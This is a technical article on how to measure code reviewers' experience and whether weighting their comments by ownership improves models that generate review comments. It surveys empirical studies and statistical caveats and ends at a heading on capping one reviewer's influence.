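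A track record is the only one of these measures that looks at what became of a person's comments:

$$Q_d(t) = \frac{\text{comments by } d \text{ that led to a change before } t}{\text{comments by } d \text{ whose outcome was known before } t}$$

A trainer needs a rule for deciding when a comment "led to a change". *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (Rahman, Roy and Kula, 2018) counted any later edit in the same pull request within ten lines of the comment. By that rule, 55.5% of 1,116 comments at a software company were useful. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird) tested several distances on Microsoft data and got the best results with one line. People judged 88% of the comments with an edit that close to be useful, and the rule identified 78% of all useful comments. A wider window includes more of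 the edits that a comment caused, but also more that it didn't cause.

### One reviewer at one moment

Suppose Ines comments on `core/locks/claim.py` on 1 June. The table computes her scores from invented project records that stop just before that comment.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Authoring ownership, repository | 400 / 4,000 commits | 0.10 |
| Authoring ownership, subsystem | 300 / 1,500 commits | 0.20 |
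| Authoring ownership, package | 60 / 120 commits | 0.50 |
| Review ownership, repository | 240 / 600 pull requests | 0.40 |
| Review ownership, subsystem | 125 / 250 pull requests | 0.50 |
| Review ownership, package | 16 / 20 pull requests | 0.80 |
| cHRev, this file | 18/30 + 10/20 + 1/(3 + 1) | 1.35 of 3 |
| WhoDo, without the workload penalty | 12/60 + 8/4 + 60/30 + 16/4 | 8.2 |
| Declared ownership | the rule `* @ines` applies | yes |
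| Track record | 300 / 400 comments | 0.75 |

Ines looks like a minor contributor by repository commits and like the leading authority by package reviews. The WhoDo score has no upper limit and is very sensitive to dates. If Ines had last reviewed the file and its folder one day ago instead of four, her score would have been 26.2 rather than 8.2, though she would have known barely more about the code. A trainer who wants to use the score as a weight would first have to convert it to a rank or compress its range.

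All of these figures exclude anything that happened after the comment. When Ines first commented in `core/locks`, she had reviewed none of the four pull requests that had closed there, so her review ownership was 0. A trainer who computed one figure per person from records up to June would score that first comment 0.80, as if an expert had written it. Lin and colleagues avoid this by recalculating ownership for each comment, using only commits made and pull requests closed before it.

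Including later history would also bias any test of whether expertise predicts good comments. If projects invite people back because their comments were good, then good comments cause high ownership later. Ownership computed from the full record would then appear to predict quality even if experience made no difference. The error is more direct with a track record, because the score includes the outcome of the comment being weighted. A reviewer with one earlier comment, which the author ignored, has a record of 0. If the author acts on the second comment and the trainer counts that outcome, the second comment gets a score of 0.5.

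The same cut-off applies to declared ownership, so the trainer should use the version of the CODEOWNERS file in force on the day. Cynthia and colleagues used a different kind of cut-off in their study of coding agents. They kept only developers who had written pull requests before January 2025, so that the experience they measured would not come from work done with agents.

### Do experienced reviewers write better comments?

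Lin and colleagues compared comments from reviewers at the two extremes of experience in their training data. The inexperienced reviewers scored zero on authoring and review ownership at all three levels. The experienced reviewers scored at least two standard deviations above the mean on all six measures. At the repository level, this meant they had reviewed at least 63% of pull requests and written at least 34% of commits. Two annotators then classified 88 random comments from each group without seeing who had written them.

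Experienced reviewers made more suggestions and explained their reasons more often, by 34 percentage points. They commented more on missing functions, invalid values, faulty logic and misuse of other components, while inexperienced reviewers commented more on naming and layout. The functional problems that inexperienced reviewers reported were mostly obvious slips, such as a misplaced semicolon.

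With 88 comments on each side, sampling error is about 15 points either way, so the gap in explanations is real. But the experienced reviewers are unusual, since only 232 of 141,259 comments qualified for their group. Commit shares add up to 100%, so at most two people in a repository can each have written 34% of its commits at any one time. The comparison is therefore between dominant maintainers and complete newcomers, and it gives little evidence about whether a reviewer with 30% ownership writes better comments than one with 10%. The annotators also recorded a comment's subject and whether it gave a reason, but not whether it was right.

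Bosu and colleagues covered the middle of the range with far more data. They interviewed seven Microsoft developers, who rated 145 comments on their own code, and then classified another 844 comments by hand. They used these to train a decision tree that sorted about 1.5 million comments from five projects into useful and not useful. As a check, five developers rated 125 comments and agreed with 87% of the tree's "useful" classifications.

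In all five projects, reviewers who had reviewed a file before made useful comments more often. Between 65% and 71% of their comments were useful, compared with 32% to 37% of those from first-time reviewers of the file. The share rose until about five earlier reviews, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. It was also 1 to 11 percentage points higher for reviewers who had changed the file before, but those who had changed it ten times did no better than those who had changed it once.

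Rahman and colleagues also found that useful comments tended to come from more experienced reviewers. Their prediction model, which combined experience with features of the text, was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing "useful", so experience and wording leave most of the difference between comments unexplained.

Turzo and Bosu (2023) found something different in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, which classified 2,500 comments from Nova, a project in the large open-source community OpenDev (formerly OpenStack). A comment that the code's author had neither acted on nor acknowledged scored 0. Any other comment received the average rating that 160 surveyed developers had given to examples of its type, from 2.7 for remarks about layout to 4.5 for problems with invalid values.

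| | Microsoft | OpenDev |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | about 1.5 million, five projects | 2,500, one project |
| Outcome | useful or not | usefulness score from 0 to 4.5 |
| Analysis | one factor at a time | 15 factors together |
| Earlier reviews of the file | strong positive effect | no significant effect |
| Earlier work on the file's code | positive in four projects, marginal in one | no significant effect |
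| Coding experience in the whole project | not examined | positive effect |
| Time in the company or project | positive, mostly in the first year | slightly negative |

In OpenDev, coding experience had a statistically clear but small effect. A reviewer who had submitted ten times as many files scored 0.13 points higher per comment, other things being equal. The odds that a comment was a false alarm rather than a report of a functional defect were also 16% lower. All 15 factors together explained very little, with a fit statistic of 0.026, where 1 is a perfect fit.

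Turzo and Bosu also counted each person's total number of reviews, but this correlated so closely with coding experience that they dropped it from the model. The coding figure therefore reflects both kinds of experience. Their results suggest that general experience in the project matters, but they don't show whether writing code makes better reviewers than reviewing does.

The Microsoft and OpenDev results on file history differ too much for sample size alone to explain. A rise of 30 percentage points in the share of useful comments, as at Microsoft, would equal about one point on the OpenDev scale. But in the OpenDev data, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the effect of earlier file reviews is only 0.09 points per tenfold increase in those reviews.

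The different methods may explain part of the difference between the Microsoft and Nova results. Microsoft's first-time reviewers of a file probably included many people who were new to the whole code base, so an analysis of one factor at a time would attribute an effect of general experience to experience with the file. Most Nova reviewers may also have already been past their first review of a file, where Microsoft saw the jump. Turzo and Bosu point to differences between commercial and open-source work and call for replications. They attribute the negative effect of time in the project to casual contributors who had been around for years but had written little code.

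Defect data is valuable here because it doesn't depend on whether an author did what a reviewer asked. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which modules were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked both authoring and reviewing experience. Turzo and Bosu cite a study at Mozilla that linked experienced reviewers to fewer bugs after review. Both results are observational, and projects may send experienced reviewers different kinds of changes.

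Together, these findings are good evidence that newcomers to a project write weaker comments on average. There is much weaker evidence that the most experienced reviewers are better than moderately experienced ones. At Microsoft, the benefit of reviewing a file levelled off after about five reviews, and Turzo and Bosu report that Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Ownership shares keep rising long after that point. A trainer who follows the Microsoft data would count earlier reviews only up to about five, so Ines, with eight earlier reviews of `claim.py`, would score no higher than a colleague with five.

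### How volume and small packages distort ownership

Review ownership counts a pull request on which someone wrote "looks good to me" the same as one on which they found a race condition. If a project assigns reviews to whoever has reviewed the most, that person's ownership also keeps rising regardless of the quality of their reviews. Researchers usually judge recommenders such as cHRev by how well these tools predict who did a review. Hajari and colleagues criticise this method because it assumes that the project chose the best person. A high accuracy score is therefore no evidence that a recommender measures expertise.

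High review volume in a small team has another drawback. Turzo and Bosu found that comments were slightly less useful the more often an author and a reviewer had reviewed each other's work. These pairs had relatively more discussion, documentation requests and false alarms, and reported fewer functional defects. Turzo and Bosu suggest that people who know each other's strengths may look less closely. A maintainer who reviews most of a project's changes will have many such pairings with its regular authors, and review ownership counts each one as added expertise.

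Commits have similar problems. A commit that reformats the whole repository counts once in every package it touches. In a package with four other commits, its author gets 20% authoring ownership even if they know nothing about the code.

Small packages distort review ownership most. If a package has had two pull requests and Ravi commented on both, his review ownership there is 1.0, higher than Ines's 0.80 from sixteen reviews. He has full ownership because nobody else came by. Statisticians often deal with small counts by pulling them towards a broader average. With $r$ for the pull requests Ravi reviewed in the package, $n$ for all closed pull requests there, and $R_{\text{sub}}$ for his review ownership in the subsystem, the adjusted figure is

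$$\tilde{R} = \frac{r + m R_{\text{sub}}}{n + m}$$

The constant $m$ sets the weight of the subsystem figure, measured in pull requests. If Ravi's subsystem figure is 0.10 and $m$ is 10, his package figure falls from 1.0 to (2 + 1)/(2 + 10) = 0.25. If Ines's subsystem figure is 0.50, her package figure falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. This technique is borrowed from elsewhere, as Lin and colleagues used the raw shares.

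### Acted-on comments and the power to merge

A track record avoids these problems, but it can seriously overstate the expertise of a reviewer who can block changes, because authors may act on that reviewer's comments just to get their changes merged. Suppose Ines has merge rights and a colleague doesn't, but their comments are equally good, and authors would act on 60% of them on merit. If authors also act on half of Ines's other comments to get their changes merged, her record is 80% and her colleague's is 60%, and a trainer would mistake that gap for a difference in expertise.

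Neither the Microsoft nor the OpenDev analysis included merge rights as a factor, so the size of this effect is unknown. Bosu and colleagues' findings show how it could go unnoticed. They found that 88% of comments were useful when the change's author didn't reply, compared with 49% when the author joined the discussion. After reading the threads, they concluded that silence very often meant the author had accepted the point. A contributor who thinks the point is wrong but wants the change merged would also stay silent.

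Comments about matters of taste can also improve a reviewer's track record. Some of the Microsoft interviewees rated nit-picking comments as only somewhat useful, but Bosu and colleagues counted them as useful, partly because they often led to changes. The words "nit" and "space" were at least twice as likely to appear in useful comments as in others. By this standard, Ines's requests for early returns improve her record as much as her warnings about locks.

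Conversely, Rahman and colleagues' rule can miss good comments, because it counts a comment as not useful if the code's author agrees with it but leaves the fix for a later pull request. Turzo and Bosu count a comment as useful if the author explicitly promises to fix the problem later, which is fairer to reviewers who raise large problems.

A trainer can reduce the effect of authority by comparing track records only among people with the same merge rights. Another check is to compare a reviewer's comments before and after they gain write access. If code authors suddenly start acting on more of the comments while the comments stay much the same, the increase is an estimate of what authority adds. The researchers cited here did not try this on review data, but a project's administrators often have the access date and the comments.

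### Reviewers who approve more over time

Even an accurate measure of past experience may be a poor guide to how carefully someone reviews now. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI coding agents in public GitHub repositories between January and July 2025. For the 173 reviewers with at least 20 such reviews, they divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.8% in the last.

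One explanation is that reviewers habituate and stop looking as hard after seeing many acceptable changes. In a wider group of 400 reviewers, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second, with 52% of reviewers approving more often and 28% less often. Approval of human-written pull requests showed no trend over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

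The agents' code may also have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve it more often. The rise remained when Yu and colleagues controlled for the calendar date, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they could not rule it out and had no data on defects after merging. Reviewers may also have learned to judge the agents' work faster without missing more defects.

Yu and colleagues found no steady decline in the comments' variety of vocabulary, information content, references to code or requests for action. They also used embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, to compare the meaning of the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's comments. The average distance between the halves was 0.44, compared with 0.33 when they shuffled the order of the comments. Reviewers' comments had changed, but in different directions for different people.

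A long history is therefore a less certain sign of reliable approvals than of reliable comments. Ownership grows as a person's reviews accumulate, so a trainer who weights accept labels by ownership could give the most weight to approvals from when the reviewer approved most readily. The same applies to preference pairs built from merged changes. Yu and colleagues studied seven months of work on agents' code, which is too short to show what happens to a maintainer over ten years. Their findings are still enough reason to compute approval rates and track records over a recent window, such as the past year, and to check whether a reviewer's later approvals led to more reverted changes before giving them extra weight.

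## Training with more weight on experienced reviewers

A trainer who has an ownership share for each comment can give more weight to comments from high-ownership reviewers. One research group has tested this twice on code review data. In *Improving Automated Code Reviews*, Lin, Treude and Thongtanunam (2024) oversampled experienced reviewers' comments, repeating them in the training set. In their follow-up, *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin and colleagues multiplied each comment's loss by a weight that rises with ownership. In both studies, favouring experienced reviewers led models to generate comments that included explanations more often and confused questions less often. The evidence that the comments were also correct more often is weaker.

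### Data, model and measures

Both studies use the CodeReviewer dataset, which comes from GitHub. Its comment-generation part does not record which pull request a comment came from, so nobody can look up the reviewer's history. Lin and colleagues therefore used the code-revision part and trained only on the submitted code and the comment. After cleaning, they kept 141,259 of the 150,406 training comments, from 519 repositories and the years 2011 to 2022. They counted 10,583 reviewer accounts, with an average of about 13 comments each.

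Every comment in the revision data came before an edit to the code. The experiments therefore test whether a reviewer's experience is informative among comments that code authors had apparently acted on, which is harder than telling useful comments from ignored ones.

Lin and colleagues started from CodeReviewer, a model with 225 million adjustable parameters, and trained each version for 30 epochs (passes through the data). The baseline gave every comment equal weight. They computed BLEU-4 on all 12,369 comments in the test set, which came from 300 other repositories. BLEU-4 scores a generated comment from 0 to 100 by how many sequences of up to four words it shares with the human one. It is a crude measure for code review, since a model can make the same point in different words or raise a different valid point.

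Annotators therefore also read 100 comments from each model. They called a comment applicable if it raised a valid suggestion or concern about the change, and separately recorded whether it made the same point as the human reviewer. They noted what kind of issue each comment raised and whether it proposed a solution, gave a reason or only expressed confusion.

### Oversampling

In the 2024 study, Lin and colleagues counted people as experienced if they had at least 5% ownership of the repository, a threshold from earlier research on ownership and software quality. They called people who met it in authoring ownership major authors, and people who met it in review ownership major reviewers. The training data for one model repeated the comments of major authors, for another those of major reviewers, and for a third only those of people who were both.

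The oversampling rate was 400%, chosen to bring the smallest group to a ratio of about 2:3 with the rest of the data. That group, people who were both major authors and major reviewers, wrote 14% of the training comments, so the ratio implies that each of their comments appears four times (56 to 86). This raises their share of the training set to 39%. By the same arithmetic, oversampling major authors raises their share from 21% to 52%, and oversampling major reviewers raises theirs from 35% to 68%.

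Lin and colleagues repeated the oversampling in the follow-up, after recalculating ownership to exclude merge commits and include general comments on a pull request. Every row in the table except BLEU-4 is a count out of 100 comments, and the ranges cover the three oversampled models.

| Measure | Equal weights, 2024 | Oversampled, 2024 | Equal weights, follow-up | Oversampled, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
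| BLEU-4 | 7.27 | 7.10–7.12 | 7.27 | 6.71–7.11 |
| Same point as the human reviewer | 15 | 16–21 | 20 | 14–19 |
| Applicable | 40 | 43–45 | 42 | 38–44 |
| Suggestions | 22 | 32–34 | 27 | 28–31 |
| Gives a reason | 4 | 9–16 | 8 | 16–20 |
| Confused questions | 6 | 1–4 | 7 | 1–3 |

Oversampling lowered BLEU-4 in both the 2024 study and its follow-up. The 2024 gains in applicable comments and in agreement with the human reviewer disappeared in the follow-up, as did most of the gain in suggestions. In both studies, oversampled models gave reasons about twice as often or more, and they asked fewer confused questions.

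The baseline's counts also rose between the studies, from 15 to 20 matches with the human reviewer and from 22 to 27 suggestions, although its BLEU-4 score was identical. The change is a rough measure of how much these counts depend on the annotation. In the 2024 study, the two annotators agreed poorly about which comments were applicable. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.35 on the first 25 samples. After they discussed their differences, one of them judged the other 75. In the follow-up, the annotators continued until kappa passed 0.8 on every measure, and they didn't know which model had written each comment, so its counts are more trustworthy.

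A 2024 result hints that a model learns to imitate the people whose comments it sees most, though the numbers are small. The model trained with major authors' comments repeated made the same point as the human reviewer 21 times, six more than the baseline. Five of those six extra matches were on the 32 test comments by people who were both major authors and major reviewers.

### Experience-aware loss functions

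A 5% threshold treats a reviewer with 6% ownership the same as one with 60%. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a continuous weight $\omega$ on the ordinary loss for a comment:

$$\omega = e^{1+o}$$

Here $o$ is the reviewer's ownership, from 0 to 1, just before the comment. It can be authoring ownership, review ownership, or the average or the larger of the two. Each of these four weightings can be measured at the repository, subsystem or package level, which gives twelve models.

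The weight is $e$ (2.72) for a reviewer with no ownership and $e^2$ (7.39) for one with full ownership, so one comment can count at most 2.72 times as much as another. The factor of $e$ that all comments share has little effect, because the training algorithm, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients (how fast the loss changes with each model parameter).

Most comments differ in weight by far less than the maximum. In Lin and colleagues' pair of examples, the warning about a null value gets 1.45 times the weight of the remark about a semicolon under package review ownership, but only 1.02 times under repository ownership. Oversampling, by contrast, gave an experienced reviewer's comment four times the weight of anyone else's.

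Including a comment four times (oversampling) produces the same total loss over a data set as giving it a weight of four, but the two methods behave differently when a model trains on small random batches. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that weighting the loss makes updates noisier than oversampling does. In an experiment on translation from English into Czech and Romanian, where Romanian had about a hundredth of the data, the variance in gradient size was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with oversampling. Oversampling learned faster but was more prone to overfitting, which means fitting the repeated examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers.

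With four copies of a comment in the training data, CodeReviewer would be trained on that comment 120 times over 30 epochs. Overfitting is therefore a plausible reason why oversampling lowered BLEU-4 while loss weighting raised it. Another is that the two methods differed in strength, since Lin and colleagues never compared them at the same ratio.

Such mild weights might not have any effect. In *Comparing Importance Sampling Based Methods for Mitigating the Effect of Class Imbalance (2024)*, multiplying the loss on rare image classes by factors from 1.5 to 10 had no significant effect on accuracy. If a model can fit all its training examples, it gains little by fitting the lightly weighted ones worse to fit the heavily weighted ones better. Weights can matter more for review comments, because different people comment differently on similar code and the model has to divide its probability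 among their comments.

### Results for the twelve weighted models

The table compares the baseline with the twelve loss-weighted models. The averages are calculated from the counts Lin and colleagues report for each model. The last column shows scores for the human comments on the same 100 code changes, where reported.

| Measure | Equal weights | Lowest of 12 | Average of 12 | Highest of 12 | Human comments |
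|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 7.27 | 7.29 | 7.48 | 7.60 | – |
| Same point as the human reviewer | 20 | 17 | 20.8 | 23 | – |
| Applicable | 42 | 37 | 47.8 | 54 | – |
| Suggestions | 27 | 24 | 31.6 | 42 | 87 |
| Gives a reason | 8 | 10 | 12.5 | 18 | 68 |
| Confused questions | 7 | 2 | 3.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Functional issues | 7 | 8 | 11.0 | 16 | 35 |

Lin and colleagues report increases of up to 5% in BLEU-4, 29% in applicable comments, 56% in suggestions and 129% in functional issues, meaning defects that can make the program fail when it runs. The last percentage is so large because the baseline found only seven such issues. The best model found 16 in 100 comments, and human reviewers raised 35.

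Those records also come from different models, so a trainer has to choose one. Weighting by authoring ownership of the subsystem produced 54 applicable comments, weighting by authoring ownership of the package produced 42 suggestions, and weighting by the average of both kinds of ownership in the package produced 16 functional issues. The model weighted by authoring ownership of the package has the best overall results, with 53 applicable comments, 42 suggestions, 15 reasons and 13 functional issues. Its comments matched the human reviewer's point 19 times, one fewer than the baseline.

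Weighting hardly changed how often any of the models found the problem that a person would find, which was about one time in five with or without weights. Lin and colleagues had not expected a change, since the test comments come from reviewers at every level of experience. The rate still matters to anyone who wants a model to find those problems.

The gain in BLEU-4 partly reflects a change in style. Lin and colleagues read the ten test comments on which each weighted model improved most over the baseline. The weighted models tended to include exact code snippets in their comments, and often quoted the line the reviewer had objected to even when the comment missed the reviewer's point. Developers generally welcome snippets, so this is an improvement, but the higher word overlap it produces doesn't necessarily reflect a better understanding of the code.

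### Why package-level weights did best

Lin and colleagues recommend package-level weights, with authoring and review ownership kept separate. The advantage appears in the averages over the four weightings at each level.

| Average of four models | Repository | Subsystem | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 7.52 | 7.45 | 7.46 |
| Same point as the human reviewer | 21.0 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| Applicable | 45.3 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
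| Suggestions | 29.5 | 30.3 | 35.0 |
| Functional issues | 9.8 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

Package weights did best on suggestions and functional issues, tied with subsystem weights on applicable comments, and did no better at matching the human comment. Package weights probably helped because finding a functional defect takes knowledge of the surrounding code, which package ownership measures more directly than repository ownership.

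Package weights may have worked better because they were stronger rather than because they picked out better reviewers. Both explanations fit the results equally well. Ownership varies more at the package level, so the same formula produces stronger weights there. For authoring ownership, a difference of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) changes the weight by a factor of 1.14 at the repository level and 1.21 at the package level. For review ownership, the factors are 1.23 and 1.31. A trainer could test this explanation by increasing the spread of the repository weights to match that of the package weights and training again.

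Lin and colleagues also argue that the levels complement each other, because models trained at different levels produced different comments. With authoring weights, between 32% and 44% of each model's applicable comments had no counterpart of the same category from the other two levels. These figures don't show that the three levels contain different information, because two training runs of one model with different random starting points would also produce different comments, and the figures come without that comparison.

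### How much could be chance?

Lin and colleagues used a one-tailed test for the difference between two proportions. For 54 applicable comments against 42, the pooled proportion is 0.48, and

$$z = \frac{0.54 - 0.42}{\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.52 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} = 1.70$$

The one-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.045, which is the probability of a gain at least this large if the two models were equally good. This test doesn't account for the possibility that weighting does harm, which was plausible because oversampling lowered BLEU-4 and one of the weighted models wrote only 37 applicable comments. The two-tailed p-value is about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +26 comments per hundred.

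The evidence for the other main results is somewhat stronger, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.03 for suggestions (42 against 27) and just under 0.05 for functional issues (16 against 7).

But each of these is the best result from twelve models. If all twelve truly wrote applicable comments 42% of the time and their results were independent, the best would still reach about 50% on average. The usual Bonferroni correction for twelve comparisons requires a p-value below 0.004, and none of the three results comes close. Of the 108 comparisons with the baseline (twelve models on nine main measures), thirteen were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce five or six. That suggests some real effect, but the comparisons aren't independent. They all use the same baseline, so if it had an unlucky run, all twelve weighted models would look better than they are. Lin and colleagues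 trained each version once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown.

However, the formula treats the samples as independent, even though all the models commented on the same 100 code changes. A paired test uses only the changes on which two models differ. If the weighted model did better on 20 changes and worse on 8, the difference would still be 12, but the two-tailed p-value would be about 0.04. If it did better on 30 and worse on 18, the evidence would be much weaker. Lin and colleagues published their annotations, so anyone could run this test.

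A larger experiment could settle the matter. It would need about 270 annotated comments per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 54% with a two-tailed test, and about 1,070 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 48%, which is close to the average of the twelve models.

### Missing controls and the test set

Even a clearly real gain might have nothing to do with reviewers' experience. The most useful missing control is a model trained with the same weights randomly reassigned among the comments. If it did as well as the model trained with the real weights, experience could not be the cause of the gain.

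The shuffling should be done within each repository, because ownership also differs between projects. It is harder to own a large share of a project with many contributors, so ownership weights tend to be higher for comments from smaller projects. The training repositories each had more than 2,500 pull requests, while the test repositories had between 1,500 and 2,500. The weights may therefore have helped simply by making the training data more like the test data. Shuffling within repositories would keep the balance between projects and remove only the information about who reviewed the code.

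The training and test sets also differ in their reviewers. By the 5% thresholds of the 2024 study, people who were both major authors and major reviewers wrote 14% of the training comments and 42% of the test comments. People who were neither major authors nor major reviewers wrote 58% and 22%. A model that learns to write like a prolific reviewer thus has an advantage on BLEU-4 that it might not have elsewhere. This advantage can't fully explain the results, since oversampling these reviewers lowered BLEU-4, even on the test comments they had written. The difference in reviewers is still a reason to report results separately for experienced and inexperienced reviewers, as Lin and colleagues did in 2024 but not in the follow-up.

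Reversing the weights would be another informative control. In 2024, Lin and colleagues planned to oversample novices for comparison, but the follow-up doesn't include that experiment. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test using developers' responses to AI review tools instead of reviewer experience. They labelled each tool's suggestions by whether the developer acted on them, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer the ones developers had acted on. They trained a second copy with the labels swapped. The model with the real labels scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher on F1, which combines the share of a tool's suggestions that are useful with the share of real issues it finds.

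Both copies saw the same text for the same amount of training, so the labels must account for most of that gap. But part of the gap comes from the harm done by the wrong labels. In the better of two set-ups, the model with the real labels beat the untrained model by only 3.3 points. A trainer using ownership weights would likewise need to compare the real weights with reversed, shuffled and equal ones.

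### Newer models and other ways to choose comments

CodeReviewer dates from 2022 and is very small by current standards. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (Yu et al., 2025) presents MelcotCR, a review model with 14 billion parameters, about 62 times as many as CodeReviewer. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of either experiment or trained a newer model with ownership weights.

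The results may not carry over to current models. The most consistent benefits of favouring experienced reviewers were more reasons and fewer confused questions, and a current model will usually give reasons if instructed to. Knowledge of what tends to break in a particular project is harder to convey through instructions, so weights might still help there. But CodeReviewer was given only the block of changed lines, so it had little chance to learn when that knowledge applied. Lin and colleagues say the missing context puts an upper limit on their method.

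Developers of newer systems have mostly selected comments by content. In *A Note on Code Quality Score*, Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Meta built on Llama 3.1 70B. They gathered about 6,000 code changes with human reviews. A Llama model then graded each comment as good or bad and rewrote it to state the issue and the reason for it. After they dropped the bad comments, about 5,000 changes remained for training. The finished system reached more than 5,000 engineers, who rated it helpful about 60% of the time. They don't describe weighting comments by the reviewer's experience.

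*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) and *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) also use language models to curate review comments. This approach doesn't assume that a senior reviewer's comment is good. But the model's preferences then determine which comments stay in the data, and a model without context on the project may remove the comments that depend most on local knowledge.

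Grading comments is also difficult. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, read 383 pairs of code and comment from CodeReviewer's comment-generation data and judged 184 of them (48%) unsuitable for training. Of these, 98 didn't ask for any change, 25 were unclear, and 61 depended on something outside the lines shown. They then asked two older OpenAI models to pick out the suitable pairs. In its best configurations, the better model reached F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) between 0.58 and 0.71.

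The proportion may be lower in the revision data that Lin and colleagues used, since an edit followed each of those comments. Missing context would still be a problem, and ownership weights could make it worse. If experienced reviewers refer more often to code elsewhere in the project, giving their comments more weight would train the model more strongly to guess about code missing from its input. A trainer should therefore remove comments that depend on such code, or supply the missing context, before adding weights. None of these works compares selecting comments by content with weighting them by experience on the same data, and a trainer could do both.

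### No measurement of individual reviewers

Neither of the two studies by Lin and colleagues measured whether a few reviewers came to dominate the trained model. Their data come from 519 repositories, so one maintainer's comments would be mixed with those of thousands of other people. But the average of 13 comments per account doesn't show how much the most active accounts wrote, and neither paper gives their share. Ownership weights also favour people who have already reviewed a lot, adding to the influence they already have from writing more comments.

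The measures they used would be unlikely to reveal that a weighted model had absorbed one maintainer's taste. Suppose the model generated Ines's usual request to rewrite a nested condition with an early return, and added that this keeps the main path unindented. An annotator could reasonably mark the comment as applicable, as a suggestion and as giving a reason, which would raise the model's score on three of the measures that improved.

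The risk is greatest for a trainer who uses reviews from only one project, which neither study tried. Lin and colleagues also advise against this, though their reason is that a single project rarely has enough comments from experienced reviewers. They suggest adding data from mature projects with a similar purpose, language and standards, which would also reduce any one maintainer's influence. They published the training comments tagged with all six ownership figures, so other researchers could match the comments to reviewer accounts and calculate how much each weighting scheme increases the largest influence shares.

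## Limiting how much one reviewer can count

A maintainer who dominates the training data is a bigger problem when the model will review other projects' code. It is fair for Ines's reviews to count heavily if the scheduler project is training a tool to review only its own code, but not if a company is training a model on those reviews to sell to other projects. A trainer should establish which case applies before choosing a limit.

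### One project or many

Ines decides on about half of the scheduler's changes and has to maintain the code afterwards. A tool that predicts her objections lets contributors address them before she reviews the change, which saves a round of review even when the objection is only about early returns. She also knows more about concurrency than her colleagues, so if her reviews had a lower weight, the tool would lose knowledge that few others can supply. Lin and colleagues point to reports of high adoption for review models trained on companies' private code, and suggest this is because these companies have experienced engineers, strict review habits and well-kept records. Another possible reason is that the models serve the same people whose reviews they were trained on.

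The tool would extend Ines's influence even within one project, though. She reviews half of the pull requests, but the tool would comment on all of them, so contributors whose usual reviewers don't care about early returns would be asked to use them. The requests would also continue after she left. Her colleagues have to work with the code too, and they are evenly split on early returns.

Programmers on other projects don't need Ines's approval, so for them the only good reason to give her more weight is that her comments are better. The number of comments someone writes is poor evidence of that. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at Meta that predicts who will review a change. The time a person had recently spent looking at the same author's changes accounted for 34% of the model's predictive power, and the number of reviews they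 had been given accounted for 31%. Having written earlier changes to the same files accounted for only 5%. The paper also cites a study at Google in which authors chose men as reviewers more often than women. A high count therefore partly reflects whom people are used to asking.

A model meant for many projects can still learn from Ines's warnings about locks, since two workers can claim the same job in any code base. That is a reason to keep her comments in the data, but it doesn't justify letting them make up half of it.

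Automatic methods for choosing weights don't remove this decision. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, started with 155,577 comparisons of chatbot answers by ordinary users and a much smaller target set of maths, science and coding comparisons. They calculated how a small change in each example's weight would alter the trained reward model's loss on the target set, and adjusted the weights to reduce that loss. On new questions of the same kind, the loss was 0.578, 15% lower than without weights. The best method that only selects examples reached 0.619. The unweighted loss works out at about 0.68, and a model that gave both answers equal probability in every comparison would have a loss of 0.69, so the weights made a large difference here.

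This method weights examples rather than people, but it would also work on code reviews. If the target set were Ines's decisions, the method would favour her comments and those of anyone who agrees with her, whereas a target set of decisions from fifty projects would favour comments consistent with decisions across those projects. The trainer therefore still has to choose the target set, even though the method sets the weights.

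### How ownership weights add to volume

Weighting by ownership gives a larger share to reviewers with high review ownership, which is the wrong direction for a general model. The table applies Lin and colleagues' loss weight, $e^{1+o}$, to the 1,000 comments in the audit's example project. It uses plausible values for review ownership, $o$, and holds them constant over time for simplicity. All comments share a factor of $e$, so the table omits it and lists the weights as $e^o$.

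| Reviewer | Comments | Review ownership | Weight per comment | Comments × weight | Influence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 911 | 61% |
| B | 200 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 270 | 18% |
| C | 100 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 116 | 8% |
| Each of twenty others | 10 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 0.7% |

A's share rises from 50% to 61%, and the effective number of reviewers falls from 3.3 to 2.4. Each comment by A counts only 1.8 times as much as one by an occasional reviewer, but A also wrote 50 times as many comments.

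Oversampling has a similar effect on A and a larger one on the occasional reviewers. If the trainer repeats the comments of everyone with at least 5% ownership four times, A ends up with 59% of the comments, and the combined share of the twenty others drops from 20% to 6%.

### Caps

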